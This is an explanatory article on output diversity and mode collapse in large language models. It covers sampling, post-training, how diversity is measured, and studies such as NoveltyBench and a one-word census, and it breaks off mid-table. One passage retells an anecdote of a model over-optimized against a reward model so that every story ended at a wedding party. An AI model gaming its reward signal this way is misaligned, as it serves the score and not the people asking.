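# Output diversity and mode collapse in large language models on open-ended questions

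## What does it mean for a model's answers to lack diversity?

A large language model is a program that continues or answers text. Most people know these models as assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. An open-ended question or request has many good answers, such as what to name a cat, what to give an uncle, or a request for a short story. A model's output diversity is the variety among its answers to such questions.

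In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) looked for that variety by giving four models the prompt "Write a story." and four rewordings of it. They ran each prompt 1,000 times on each model, collecting 20,000 stories. Nothing in the prompts suggested a setting, a hero or a period, yet 51% of the stories included a lighthouse, and more than a quarter included the name Elias. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". In one story by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Elias has kept an obsidian lighthouse for forty years and tends a captured nebula instead of a lamp.

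Someone who asked for one story and got that one would have little reason to complain. The repetition shows only across many answers, so casual use does not reveal it, as the essayist Gwern remarks in *Generative AI mode collapse*. Repetition is not always a fault. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) contrasts open-ended questions with ones like "What is the capital of France?", where any departure from the usual answer is an error. A model's answers lack diversity, in the sense used here, when they cluster even though other answers would have been just as good.

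### How a model produces an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the score of token i. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model scores the vocabulary afresh. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, gives the example of "umbrella", which a model might write as "um" and then "brella":

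P("umbrella") = P("um") × P("brella" | "um")

If "um" has a probability of 0.2, and "brella" follows it nine times in ten, the model answers "umbrella" in 18% of draws.

Each request brings a new draw, so the answer can change from one request to the next. How often it does depends on how probability is spread across the possible answers. If fifty trees are equally probable replies to "Name a tree," two draws will agree 2% of the time. If one tree has 90% of the probability, both draws will produce that tree 81% of the time. The draws are equally random in both cases, so the extra repetition comes entirely from the distribution.

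The mode of the distribution is the most probable answer. Picking the most probable token at each step does not always produce it. If one first token has a probability of 0.6 and leads to six equally likely answers, each of those answers has a probability of 0.1. If the only other first token has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single answer, that answer is the mode, even though it starts with the less probable token.

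Two settings change how tokens are sampled without changing the model. One is temperature, written T, which divides every score before the softmax, so the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is raised to the power 1/T. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their ratio is nine to one. At a temperature of 2, the ratio falls to three to one, and the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio rises to eighty-one to one. Near zero, sampling always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Jo points out that no temperature can change the order of the tokens, so a token that the model ranks too low stays too low.

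The other setting, top-p, cuts off the improbable tokens. The software adds up probabilities, starting with the most probable token, until the sum reaches p, and discards the remaining tokens. In the example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With top-p at 0.5, the software picks only from A and B.

Developers have long been able to set both values themselves, but some companies are removing the option. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores them, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash also ignores them, according to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, who cites Google's documentation. Experiments are needed to show how much variety the settings can restore in models that still accept them.

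### From base model to assistant

The model learns these scores in training. Developers first train a network to predict the next token across a huge amount of text. This produces a base model, which will continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. This first stage does not train the model to favour a continuation beyond its frequency in the text. If a third of the texts that open in a certain way continue with one word and two thirds with another, the model predicts best by giving those words probabilities of one third and two thirds.

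All later training is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the base model on instructions paired with example answers. The model is still trained to predict text, but on a far smaller and more selective set of texts.

Preference training comes next and uses judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements, and then adjust the assistant so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the judged pairs of answers.

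A further training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards answers that a program confirms are correct, such as the right result of a calculation or code that passes its tests.

Few companies publish the intermediate versions of their models. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo 3 family, and Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, lists the stages as base model, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Researchers can give each version the same prompt and see at which stage the answers become less diverse.

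### Repetition, similarity and lists

The lighthouse stories show two phenomena that are easy to confuse. The first is within-model repetition, which is similarity among one model's repeated answers to the same prompt. For example, Gemini wrote the name "Elias" more than 10,000 times per million words and "Mara" almost never. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini wrote "Mara" about as often as Gemini wrote "Elias", the OLMo model used "Elara" most often, and Claude hardly used any of the three.

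All four models used the word "lighthouse" at rates between about 1,300 and 9,000 per million words, against 5.5 in the contemporary novels that Hamilton and Mimno used for comparison. This is an example of between-model similarity, which means that different models give similar answers to the same prompt. It matters to anyone who consults several assistants hoping for independent suggestions.

A model can often repeat its own answers without giving the same answers as other models. But if two models often agree with each other, at least one of them must also repeat itself often. This holds at least when agreement means giving exactly the same answer, because two models cannot match each other more often than the more repetitive one matches itself.

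To see both, a researcher has to ask several models the same question several times each, because a single answer doesn't show whether a model usually gives it. Parikh gave 105 models prompts such as "Name a tree", repeating each prompt eight times per model.

A third kind of sameness occurs within a single reply. *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2026) uses prompts like "Name 10 Hollywood actors". Each name in the list depends on the names before it, so the model can easily avoid repeating an actor, but it may still list ten stars of one generation. It may also give a varied list and then name the same ten actors on the next request. Dhingra similarly distinguishes diversity across responses from pluralism within one response, and complains that the field's vocabulary is fragmented. A statement that a model "lacks diversity" means little unless it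 specifies which answers the researchers compared.

### Where the term "mode collapse" comes from

The usual name for this narrowness, "mode collapse", predates chatbots and was first applied to generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two competing neural networks: a generator that turns random numbers into, say, images, and a discriminator that learns to tell those images from real ones. "Mode" here means any peak in the distribution of the data, not just the single most probable answer. Real data tend to have many modes, perhaps one for each handwritten digit or each breed of dog. According to *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), the name comes from generators that produce samples from only some of the modes.

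Collapse can happen because a generator trained against a fixed discriminator does best by always producing the image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, the generator switches to another that is rated highly, and the cycle repeats. According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), complete collapse is rare, but generators commonly collapse in part, for example by producing images with the same colours or textures, or several views of one dog.

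The term "mode collapse" became widely known among people who work on language models through *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post published on 8 November 2022 by Janus, a pseudonymous writer then working at the AI safety company Conjecture. Janus described mode collapse as "drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns". The post compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1, text-davinci-002 replied almost identically every time that there is no one answer to this question. For most tokens in the reply, its top choice had an extremely high probability, often above 99%. The base model's replies varied far more.

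*Mysteries of mode collapse* also makes a stronger claim, that the modes are often attractors. Janus would rewrite a sentence in the middle of a reply and let the model continue from there. The model took account of the change for as long as it had to for the text to make sense, then returned to the original ending, once word for word. Janus had found nothing like this in the base model, even at low temperatures, and concluded that training had done more than lower the temperature. The comparison was slightly inexact because, as Janus says in a footnote, text-davinci-002 probably descended from a different base model than the one used for comparison.

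The post's original title, "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", was wrong about text-davinci-002. In a correction at the top of the post, Janus reports evidence from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained this model with RLHF. Readers should substitute "mystery method" wherever the post says the model was trained with RLHF, but the observations of its behaviour stand. Janus had attributed the model's oddities to RLHF in discussions with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected.

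OpenAI later disclosed that it had trained the model with a form of supervised fine-tuning. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up post from March 2023, explains that the company used highly rated samples, which were answers written by people and model answers that human raters had scored seven out of seven.

The correction does not rule out RLHF as a cause. The model-written samples came mainly from models that OpenAI had already given some post-training, and if RLHF had narrowed the output of any of those models, fine-tuning on their samples could have passed the narrowness on. Janus also retells an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, about a model that the company had accidentally over-optimized for text that a reward model scored as positive. Its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Parikh still credits Janus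 with the earliest account of mode collapse in RLHF-tuned models, but that description fits the wedding-party model better than text-davinci-002.

Usage has since broadened. The follow-up post defines mode collapse as a large rise in a model's confidence together with a fall in the entropy, or spread, of its output. Gwern uses the term for almost any loss of creativity after post-training, including the recognisable look of generated pictures. Both usages compare the model with an earlier state of itself. A simpler definition is that a model's answers concentrate on one or a few modes although many other answers would be equally good. This definition requires no earlier model and leaves the cause open, so it can apply even to a base model. A GAN has collapsed if it misses part of its training data, but an assistant has no single body of data that it ought to reproduce, so this definition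 compares its answers with the range of good answers to the question.

### Model collapse is something else

Mode collapse is different from model collapse, which *Context Collapse* (2026) defines as the decline of a generative model that developers repeatedly train on the output of its earlier versions. Developers train the first model on real data, the second on samples from the first, and so on. Rare content that is missing from one model's samples is likely to be missing from the next model too.

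*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the process with a bell curve, an example from earlier work by Shumailov and colleagues. Each round fits a curve to a set of points, then draws the same number of new points from that curve for the next round to fit. Over many rounds, the curve's spread shrinks towards zero and its centre wanders. The wandering, rather than the loss of variety, makes the expected distance from the original curve grow without limit.

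"Model collapse" and "mode collapse" are easy to confuse because researchers sometimes use them for the same thing. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 publications, including any rise in error, the loss of rare data, and the appearance of data unlike anything in the original. Another of the eight is the disappearance or blurring of whole modes, which some researchers call "mode collapse". The confusion goes back at least to *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), which lists a generator's loss of modes as a type of "model collapse".

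Model collapse takes a succession of models, each trained on the previous one's output, while anyone can observe mode collapse in a single model by asking it the same question repeatedly. The two may reinforce each other, since a model that keeps writing stories about lighthouses adds more lighthouses to the training data of any model trained on those stories. Schaeffer and colleagues think the direst forecasts of model collapse unrealistically assume that developers discard all their earlier data at every generation. They would rather people focus on the loss of diversity already happening.

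## How is the diversity of answers measured?

Researchers have dozens of ways to turn a set of answers into a number that measures its diversity. One example can illustrate most of them. Suppose a model receives the request "Name a fruit" ten times and answers apple seven times, mango twice and durian once.

### One-word answers

The simplest measure is modal share, the fraction of all answers that equal the most common one. Here it is 70%, whether the other three answers are the same or different.

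Shannon entropy takes every answer into account. It builds on surprisal, which is higher for rarer answers:

s(a) = −log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the answer's share of the total. Apple has a surprisal of 0.51 bits, mango 2.32 and durian 3.32, and each additional bit means that an answer is half as common. Entropy is the average surprisal of all the answers:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a) = 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 ≈ 1.16 bits

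Bits are hard to interpret, so researchers often convert entropy into an effective number of answers, 2 to the power H. In the example this is about 2.2, so the ten answers are slightly more diverse than an even split between two fruits. Ecologists use the same conversion to measure species diversity. Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that effective numbers can be compared by ratio, because doubling the number of equally common answers doubles the score.

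These measures can rank two sets differently. If the model had answered apple five times and mango five times, its modal share would fall to 50%, which suggests more diversity, but its effective number would also fall, to 2.0, which suggests less. The disagreement is over how much rare answers should count. Hill numbers, a family of effective numbers from ecology, make that choice explicit through a setting q:

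D(q) = (Σ p(a)^q)^(1/(1−q))

At q = 0, every different answer counts equally, and the example scores 3. As q approaches 1, the score approaches 2.2, the usual effective number. At q = 2 the score is 1.85, and as q grows without limit, it approaches 1.43, which is 1 divided by the share of the most common answer. An effective number near two can describe two equally common answers or one dominant answer with a few rare ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore read it together with the share of the most common answer in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*

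All of this describes one model's repetition. To compare a model with others, Parikh scores its answers by their surprisal among the answers of all the other models in the one-word census:

s(a) = −log₂ [(count(a) + 1) / (N + V)]

Here count(a) is how often the other models gave the answer, N is the total number of their answers, and V is the number of different answers that either side gave. Adding 1 keeps an answer that nobody else gave from having infinite surprisal. If the ten fruits came from the other models, a model that answered apple would score 0.70 bits, one that answered durian would score 2.70, and one that answered fig, which none of the others gave, would score 3.81. The added 1 affects scores a good deal with ten answers but very little with the roughly 800 per category in the census.

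A model that outputs "durian" every time gets a high score even though its answers never vary, so Parikh also reports self-distinctness, the number of different answers divided by the number of samples. In the example, self-distinctness is 3/10.

### Overlap in wording

Exact matching is of little use for longer replies, because almost any two paragraphs differ somewhere. An older family of measures counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The distinct-n score is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. The sentences "I would pick a fresh apple" and "I would pick a fresh mango" together contain twelve words, seven of them different, so their distinct-1 score is 0.58.

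Longer texts tend to score lower because common words recur. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) correct for length. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) define the measure as

EAD = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

where T is the total number of n-grams, U the number of different ones and V the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different n-grams one would expect from T random draws in which every vocabulary item was equally likely. If the vocabulary consisted of 20 fruits, ten such draws would produce about eight different fruits. The model produced three, so its score is 3/8.03, or 0.37. Karouzos and colleagues average the score over n-grams of one to five words.

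Self-BLEU compares pairs of answers from the same set. It uses BLEU, a metric from machine translation that measures how many of one text's n-grams also occur in another, and averages the scores across pairs, so a high value means low diversity. The apple and mango sentences would get a high self-BLEU score although they recommend different fruits. "A crisp apple" and "Apples, always" would get a low score because they share no words, even though both recommend apples.

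### Similarity in meaning

Embeddings are meant to solve this problem. A separate network converts each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, and has learned to give texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The most common diversity score averages this similarity over all pairs of answers and subtracts the result from 1. We can apply it to the fruits without an embedding model by giving identical answers a similarity of 1 and different answers a similarity of 0. Ten answers form 45 pairs, of which 22 match, so the mean similarity is 0.49 and the diversity score, or mean distance, is 0.51.

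Rao's quadratic entropy is a close relative. It is the expected distance between two answers drawn at random, when the same answer may be drawn twice:

Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

With the same all-or-nothing distances, Q is 0.46. If we treat mango and durian, both tropical, as half as far apart as either is from apple, Q falls to 0.44. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Q measures how tightly answers cluster, but not how many directions they spread in.

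Average distances also become insensitive when there are many different answers. Twenty equally common, completely different answers give a Q of 0.95, and forty give 0.975, though the second set has twice as many. Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi score to avoid this. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all n answers and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, λ₁ to λₙ, add up to 1 and describe how the variation divides among independent directions. The score is the effective number of those directions:

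VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If the three fruits have nothing in common, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the score is 2.23, as before. If mango and durian have a similarity of 0.5, the score falls to 2.15. The ordinary effective number cannot make this adjustment because, as *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) explains, Hill numbers ignore similarity between species. The Vendi score accounts for similarity, but any faults in the embeddings used to measure it also affect the score.

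Researchers have little basis for choosing among such measures. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, collected 21 that use embeddings and found that some were the same calculation under different names, while others shared a name but were calculated differently. They tested all 21 on three components of diversity: variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items divide among them) and disparity (how different the categories are). In the fruit example, variety is three, balance is the 7:2:1 split, and disparity depends on how much a durian differs from an apple.

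Su and colleagues built series of datasets in which only one of three components of diversity changed, and checked whether each measure moved in the right direction. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several others on all three components, and graph entropy did best overall. But each dataset had 10,000 items, so the ranking may not hold for ten or sixteen answers to one prompt.

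### When wording and meaning disagree

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, separated diversity of meaning from diversity of wording. They asked crowd workers to write sets of replies to a prompt with either varied or similar content, and to vary the wording in both cases. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one set includes "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?". In another set, every reply means roughly "not much", such as "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful."

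N-gram measures were poor at distinguishing the two kinds of set. Measures based on neural networks did better, and human raters did much better than either. In a second test, n-gram scores closely followed a language model's temperature, so Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text rather than its content.

Lexical and semantic measures can move in opposite directions, so whether a model appears more diverse can depend on which is used. Karouzos and colleagues compared 16 stories per prompt from the OLMo 3 base model with 16 from OLMo 3 Think, a post-trained version that reasons before it answers. Lexical diversity, measured by EAD, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think. Semantic diversity, measured by mean embedding distance, fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

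Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that post-trained models use varied wording to express the same content may be too strong. EAD pools the n-grams of all 16 stories, so repeating phrases within one story also lowers the score. Some of the rise in EAD may therefore reflect less repetition within stories. The stories also differed in content. On a measure that uses a classifier to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another, Think's stories contradicted each other more than they implied each other.

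Embedding similarity also matches readers' judgements imperfectly. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning and form, with three ratings for each pair. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the meaning ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement in the ordering of the pairs. Its correlation with the form ratings was 0.140, too small to distinguish from chance. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation with meaning to 0.606.

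Plain BLEU reached 0.538, which seems to conflict with Tevet and Berant's finding. Ordinary answers that say the same thing often share words, but their crowd workers had been told to vary the words whatever the content, which removed that link. With 90 pairs, the exact ranking of these measures is uncertain, but high embedding similarity alone is weak evidence that a reader would find two answers alike. One pair had a similarity of 0.852, yet raters gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

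### What to compare a similarity score with

Even a perfect measure of similarity would be hard to interpret on its own. Two short metaphors about time will have close embeddings because they share a topic, form and length, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a pickpocket. Scores therefore need to be compared with a baseline, the similarity expected without any collapse, and the choice of baseline can determine whether the answers appear to show collapse.

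Schaeffer and colleagues show that the meaning of a similarity score depends heavily on the baseline. Answers to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, while answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas had a median of 0.70 to 0.72. A similarity of 0.75 therefore looks like near-total collapse when compared with answers to unrelated prompts, but is unremarkable for different ideas on the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold behind a much-discussed claim that models have converged. The best baseline would be many people's answers to the same prompts, but few studies collect them.

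Qiu and colleagues use two reference points, one at each end. They measure the average distance between answers from the same model, from different models, and from random pairs across all prompts and models, and combine them:

N = (D_random − D_different) / (D_random − D_same)

N is 1 if a model's answer is no further from another model's answer than from a second answer by the same model, and 0 if it is as far from the other model's answer as from a random text. Measured with embeddings, the distance was 0.895 to a random text, 0.176 to another model's answer and 0.101 to a second answer by the same model, which gives N = 0.91. With BLEU, N was only 0.34, so the models' answers overlapped much less in wording than in topic and general meaning.

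The upper reference point still has the weakness that Schaeffer and colleagues describe, because most random pairs are answers to different prompts. The further apart those pairs are, the closer N comes to 1, regardless of the gap between the models. In embedding distance, answers from different models were 74% further apart than answers from the same model, a difference that readers would not infer from a score of 0.91.

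### Wrong answers also count as varied

If the model had answered "spanner" instead of "durian", every measure for one-word answers would give the same result, and most embedding measures would report more diversity. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) reports the same problem with whole sentences, because a random set can look diverse in both form and content. A measure that doesn't account for quality therefore rewards a model for errors and incoherence.

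Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose counting only acceptable answers. Their effective semantic diversity is

(number of different valid meanings) / (number of answers)

The original fruit answers score 3/10, and the set with the spanner scores 2/10. Validity and meaning are hard to define for prose, so Shypula and colleagues began with computer programs, using 108 tasks that specify a program's input but not what the program should do with it. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns a result. Two programs have the same meaning if they return the same results.

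Models with preference training often scored lower than base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning on diversity measures that ignored quality, but they scored higher on effective semantic diversity, which takes quality into account. Their working programs were less varied, but they produced enough additional working programs to raise their overall score. Stories can't be checked by running them, so a language model judged both their quality and their similarity, and the preference-trained models again scored higher.

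The result depends partly on the formula used. Because the simple ratio changes with the number of samples, Shypula and colleagues also use a version that averages over pairs of programs. As written, the pairwise formula counts a working program and a broken one as different from each other. A model that wrote the same working program five times and also wrote five broken programs would score 25/45, or 0.56, on the pairwise version, but only 0.1 on the simple ratio. The pairwise score could rise just because more copies of the same program worked.

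Karouzos and colleagues separate the two effects by measuring diversity twice, once among all answers and once among the correct ones. If diversity falls only in the first measurement, the model has mostly stopped making varied mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the fall in diversity remained among correct answers, compared with less than 10% on HumanEval, a programming test. This method needs answers that a program can check, so it cannot show what happened to the stories.

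### NoveltyBench

A more direct approach is to group answers that express the same idea and count the groups. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *NoveltyBench*, a standard test with 1,100 prompts. They wrote 100 of the prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "What's the best car to get in 2023?", and selected the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT.

The researchers put two answers in different groups if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different names go in the same group. The researchers judged 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to make the same judgement. Software then takes a model's answers in order and compares each one with a random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a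 new group if none does. The score, called distinct-k, is the number of groups among k answers, so the ten fruits would have a distinct-10 of 3.

A second score, utility, adds quality and the user's patience. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability p, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8. A repeated idea is worth nothing, and a new one is worth its quality u, from 1 to 10, as estimated by a reward model:

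utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σᵢ p^(i−1) × newᵢ × uᵢ

where newᵢ is 1 if answer i starts a new group and 0 otherwise. If apple comes first, mango fourth and durian tenth, and each is worth 10, the total is 3.7. Ten different answers of that quality would score 10.

Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility (maximum 10) |
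|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct answers of all 20 models but had a lower utility than GPT-4o, which again shows why measures of diversity should also account for quality. Within a family, larger models tended to be less diverse, but Llama's 405-billion-parameter model gave more distinct answers (3.20) than its 70-billion-parameter model (2.49).

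As a human baseline, Zhang and colleagues had eight people at their own institution answer the 100 handwritten prompts. As a group, these people gave more diverse answers than Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Pro did when sampled eight times each. Asked about the best car, they named eight different ones, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five replies printed in the paper. The baseline probably understates human diversity, since everyone came from the same institution. But it compares eight people with one model, and any one of those people would probably name the same car each time.

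The sorting is also imperfect. On 100 pairs kept out of training, the small model agreed with human judgement 79% of the time according to the main text of *NoveltyBench*, and 71% according to its appendix. A more varied set of answers requires more comparisons, so the model has more chances to merge two different ideas by mistake. The scores may therefore understate the diversity of the most diverse models.

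NoveltyBench's scores exist in two versions. The leaderboard on its website gives every model exactly one more distinct answer than the paper does, for example 3.65 instead of 2.65 for GPT-4o mini. Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench* documents an independent rerun of that model in December 2025 that produced 2.62, which supports the paper's figures. The leaderboard's entries all date from March 2025 and cover models that their makers have since replaced. Researchers still use the test to compare methods. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026), for example, reports that PRISM, a technique that can be added to any model, raised GPT-4o mini's distinct score by 28%.

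## What do models say when asked for one pick, a number or a list?

One-word answers avoid most measurement problems because two answers are either the same word or different words. For the October 2026 version of the One-Word Census, Parikh sent each of 96 requests eight times to each of 105 models from more than twenty developers, at a requested temperature of 1. Every request ended with "Reply with one word only." Software then lowercased the replies, merged plurals with singulars and counted exact matches among about 78,000 valid answers.

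### One word from 105 models

For many categories, nearly all the models gave the same answer.

| Request | Most common answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Name a desert | Sahara | 99% |
| Name a mountain | Everest | 96% |
| Name a tree | oak | 95% |
| Name a tool | hammer | 95% |
| Name a flower | rose | 92% |
| Name a painter | Picasso | 59% |
| Pick a word | serendipity | 46% |
| Name a gemstone | diamond | 30% |
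| Name a virtue | honesty | 23% |

The most common answer made up at least 80% of responses in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58% in the median category. "Pick a word" is the most surprising case because it allows any English word. The models gave "serendipity" in 372 of 816 answers, although it is rarer in ordinary text than most of the other 121 words they gave. "Apple" came second, with 44 answers.

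The 87 models from the larger US, Chinese and enterprise developers had a mean modal share of 64%, compared with 56% for the other 18, so small or eccentric models are not responsible for this concentration. The 87 models also answered "serendipity" more often (49% against 28%).

The one-word instruction is not the main cause either. Parikh repeated the requests without it and recorded the first answer in each reply. Oak was still the most common tree, at 95%, and rose fell only from 93% to 85%. Names of people are an exception. Without the instruction, the most common painter was Vincent van Gogh, whose name does not fit in one word. Small changes of wording can also matter. A subset of 44 models, asked for "a precious stone" instead of a gemstone, answered "diamond" 88% of the time.

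When a model does not give the most common answer, it usually gives the second most common one. Mustard makes up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup, Tesla makes up 95% of the inventor answers other than Edison, and mango makes up 77% of the fruit answers other than apple.

### Which models conform most?

Parikh ranks the models by average surprisal, which is higher when other models rarely give the same answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conformist, at 1.00 bit, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 (1.12) and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash (1.13). Microsoft's Phi-4 was the least conformist, at 5.30 bits, which makes its typical answer about twenty times rarer than Opus 4.5's. Hermes 4 70B (3.68) and DeepSeek v3.2 (3.23) were the next least conformist. Heavily post-trained assistants from the large companies tend to be more conformist than lightly trained models and those tuned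 for role-play.

In 32% of its answers, Phi-4 named something that no other model did, but some of these answers were wrong. Parikh checked 22 of them and found 15 valid, such as "chrysanthemum" for a flower. Most of the other seven did not belong to the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

Claude Fable 5 gives unusual answers but hardly varies them. It answered "gouda" all eight times it was asked for a cheese and "mango" all eight times it was asked for a fruit. WizardLM-2 scores higher, at 3.04 bits, mainly because it gives a wider range of answers. Either model offers a user who asks once a change from cheddar and apple, but asking again adds variety only with WizardLM-2.

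Related models also resemble each other in their rare answers. For 56 of the 93 models with a relative in the census, the model with the most similar rare answers was a relative. Parikh would expect about 43 such matches if the models differed only in how often they avoid the common answers and how far down the ranking they go.

Newer models are not clearly more conformist than older ones of similar size. Across six major developers' lines of models, surprisal falls with release order (rank correlation −0.27), but this correlation mixes age with size, because a line can begin with a large model and end with a small one, as Gemini's does in the census. When Parikh compares flagships only with flagships and small models only with small models, the correlation shrinks to −0.12, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

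The average trend is weak, but model families moved in opposite directions. GPT models fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and the Gemini, Grok and Qwen lines also became more conformist. Claude models did too until Opus 4.5, then reversed unevenly. Opus 5 scored 1.67 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98, but Opus 5.5 scored 1.35. The decline is clear without Claude, but Parikh chose to exclude it after seeing the results, so this is only a hypothesis for a future test.

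### Are people any more varied?

People also think of oaks before hornbeams, so concentrated answers alone don't show that something is wrong with the models. Parikh compares the models with category norms that the psychologists Van Overschelde, Rawson and Dunlosky published in 2004, which record how many people gave each member of a category as their first response. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that the norms share with the census. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first responses. For trees, oak made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of people's.

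The models also rarely give some answers that many people give first. When asked for a fruit, 14% of people named orange first, but it made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers. The clearest exception to the overall pattern is countries, where most participants named their own.

These averages count eight answers from each model but one from each person. For the 14 categories with complete human data, Parikh also gives each model a single vote, for its most frequent answer. The models' top answer then gets 75% of their votes, while the people's top answer gets 34% of theirs. The effective number of answers is 2.2 among models and 8.9 among people. Although 92% of the models' votes went to answers that at least one person also gave, the models covered far less of the human range.

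The exact gap between people and models is uncertain because the two procedures differ. People listed as many members of a category as they could, and only their first answers count here, whereas models were asked for just one. Someone who knows that a list will follow may begin with the obvious. The participants were also American undergraduates from around 2004, and a broader population would probably have given more varied answers. Both differences probably understate human variety, which makes the gap look smaller. The choice of categories makes it look larger, because the models' top answers are unusually dominant in the 20 shared categories.

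### Random numbers

A model asked to name a tree has some reason to favour the oak, because no other tree is quite as good an example. It has no such reason to favour any answer when asked for a random number, so every number should ideally be equally likely. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, measured how far models depart from this ideal by calculating the models' output probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. The prompt asked for a random whole number from 1 to an upper limit, N, with no other text.

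For each integer n, the calculation adds up the probabilities of two spellings, one with a space in front and one without:

P(n) = Σᵥ P(v) × P(stop | v)

Here v is a spelling, P(v) is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the last factor is the probability that the model stops after writing it. Without that factor, some answers of "17" could also count as answers of "1", because a model may write the two digits separately. Ansari then divides each probability by the total for all valid integers and calculates the distance from an even distribution:

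TV = ½ Σₙ |P(n) − 1/N|

This distance, called total variation, is the share of probability that would have to move to make every number equally likely.

Ansari compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers had post-trained to follow requests. When choosing numbers up to 30, every tuned version spread its choices less evenly than its base model. The distance from an even spread rose least for SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260, and most for Google's Gemma 3 4B, from 0.135 to 0.966. When its reply had to begin with "Answer:", the tuned Gemma gave 17 with a probability above 99.9%. At a temperature of 1, adding the cut-off used in top-p sampling changed the distance by a median of only 0.035, so the cut-off is not responsible for the increase.

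The most probable number depends on the range the model is given. For each number, the table shows how many of the 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format, and how many of the 16 base models, gave it the highest probability.

| Range | Favourite of tuned models | Favourite of base models |
|---|---|---|
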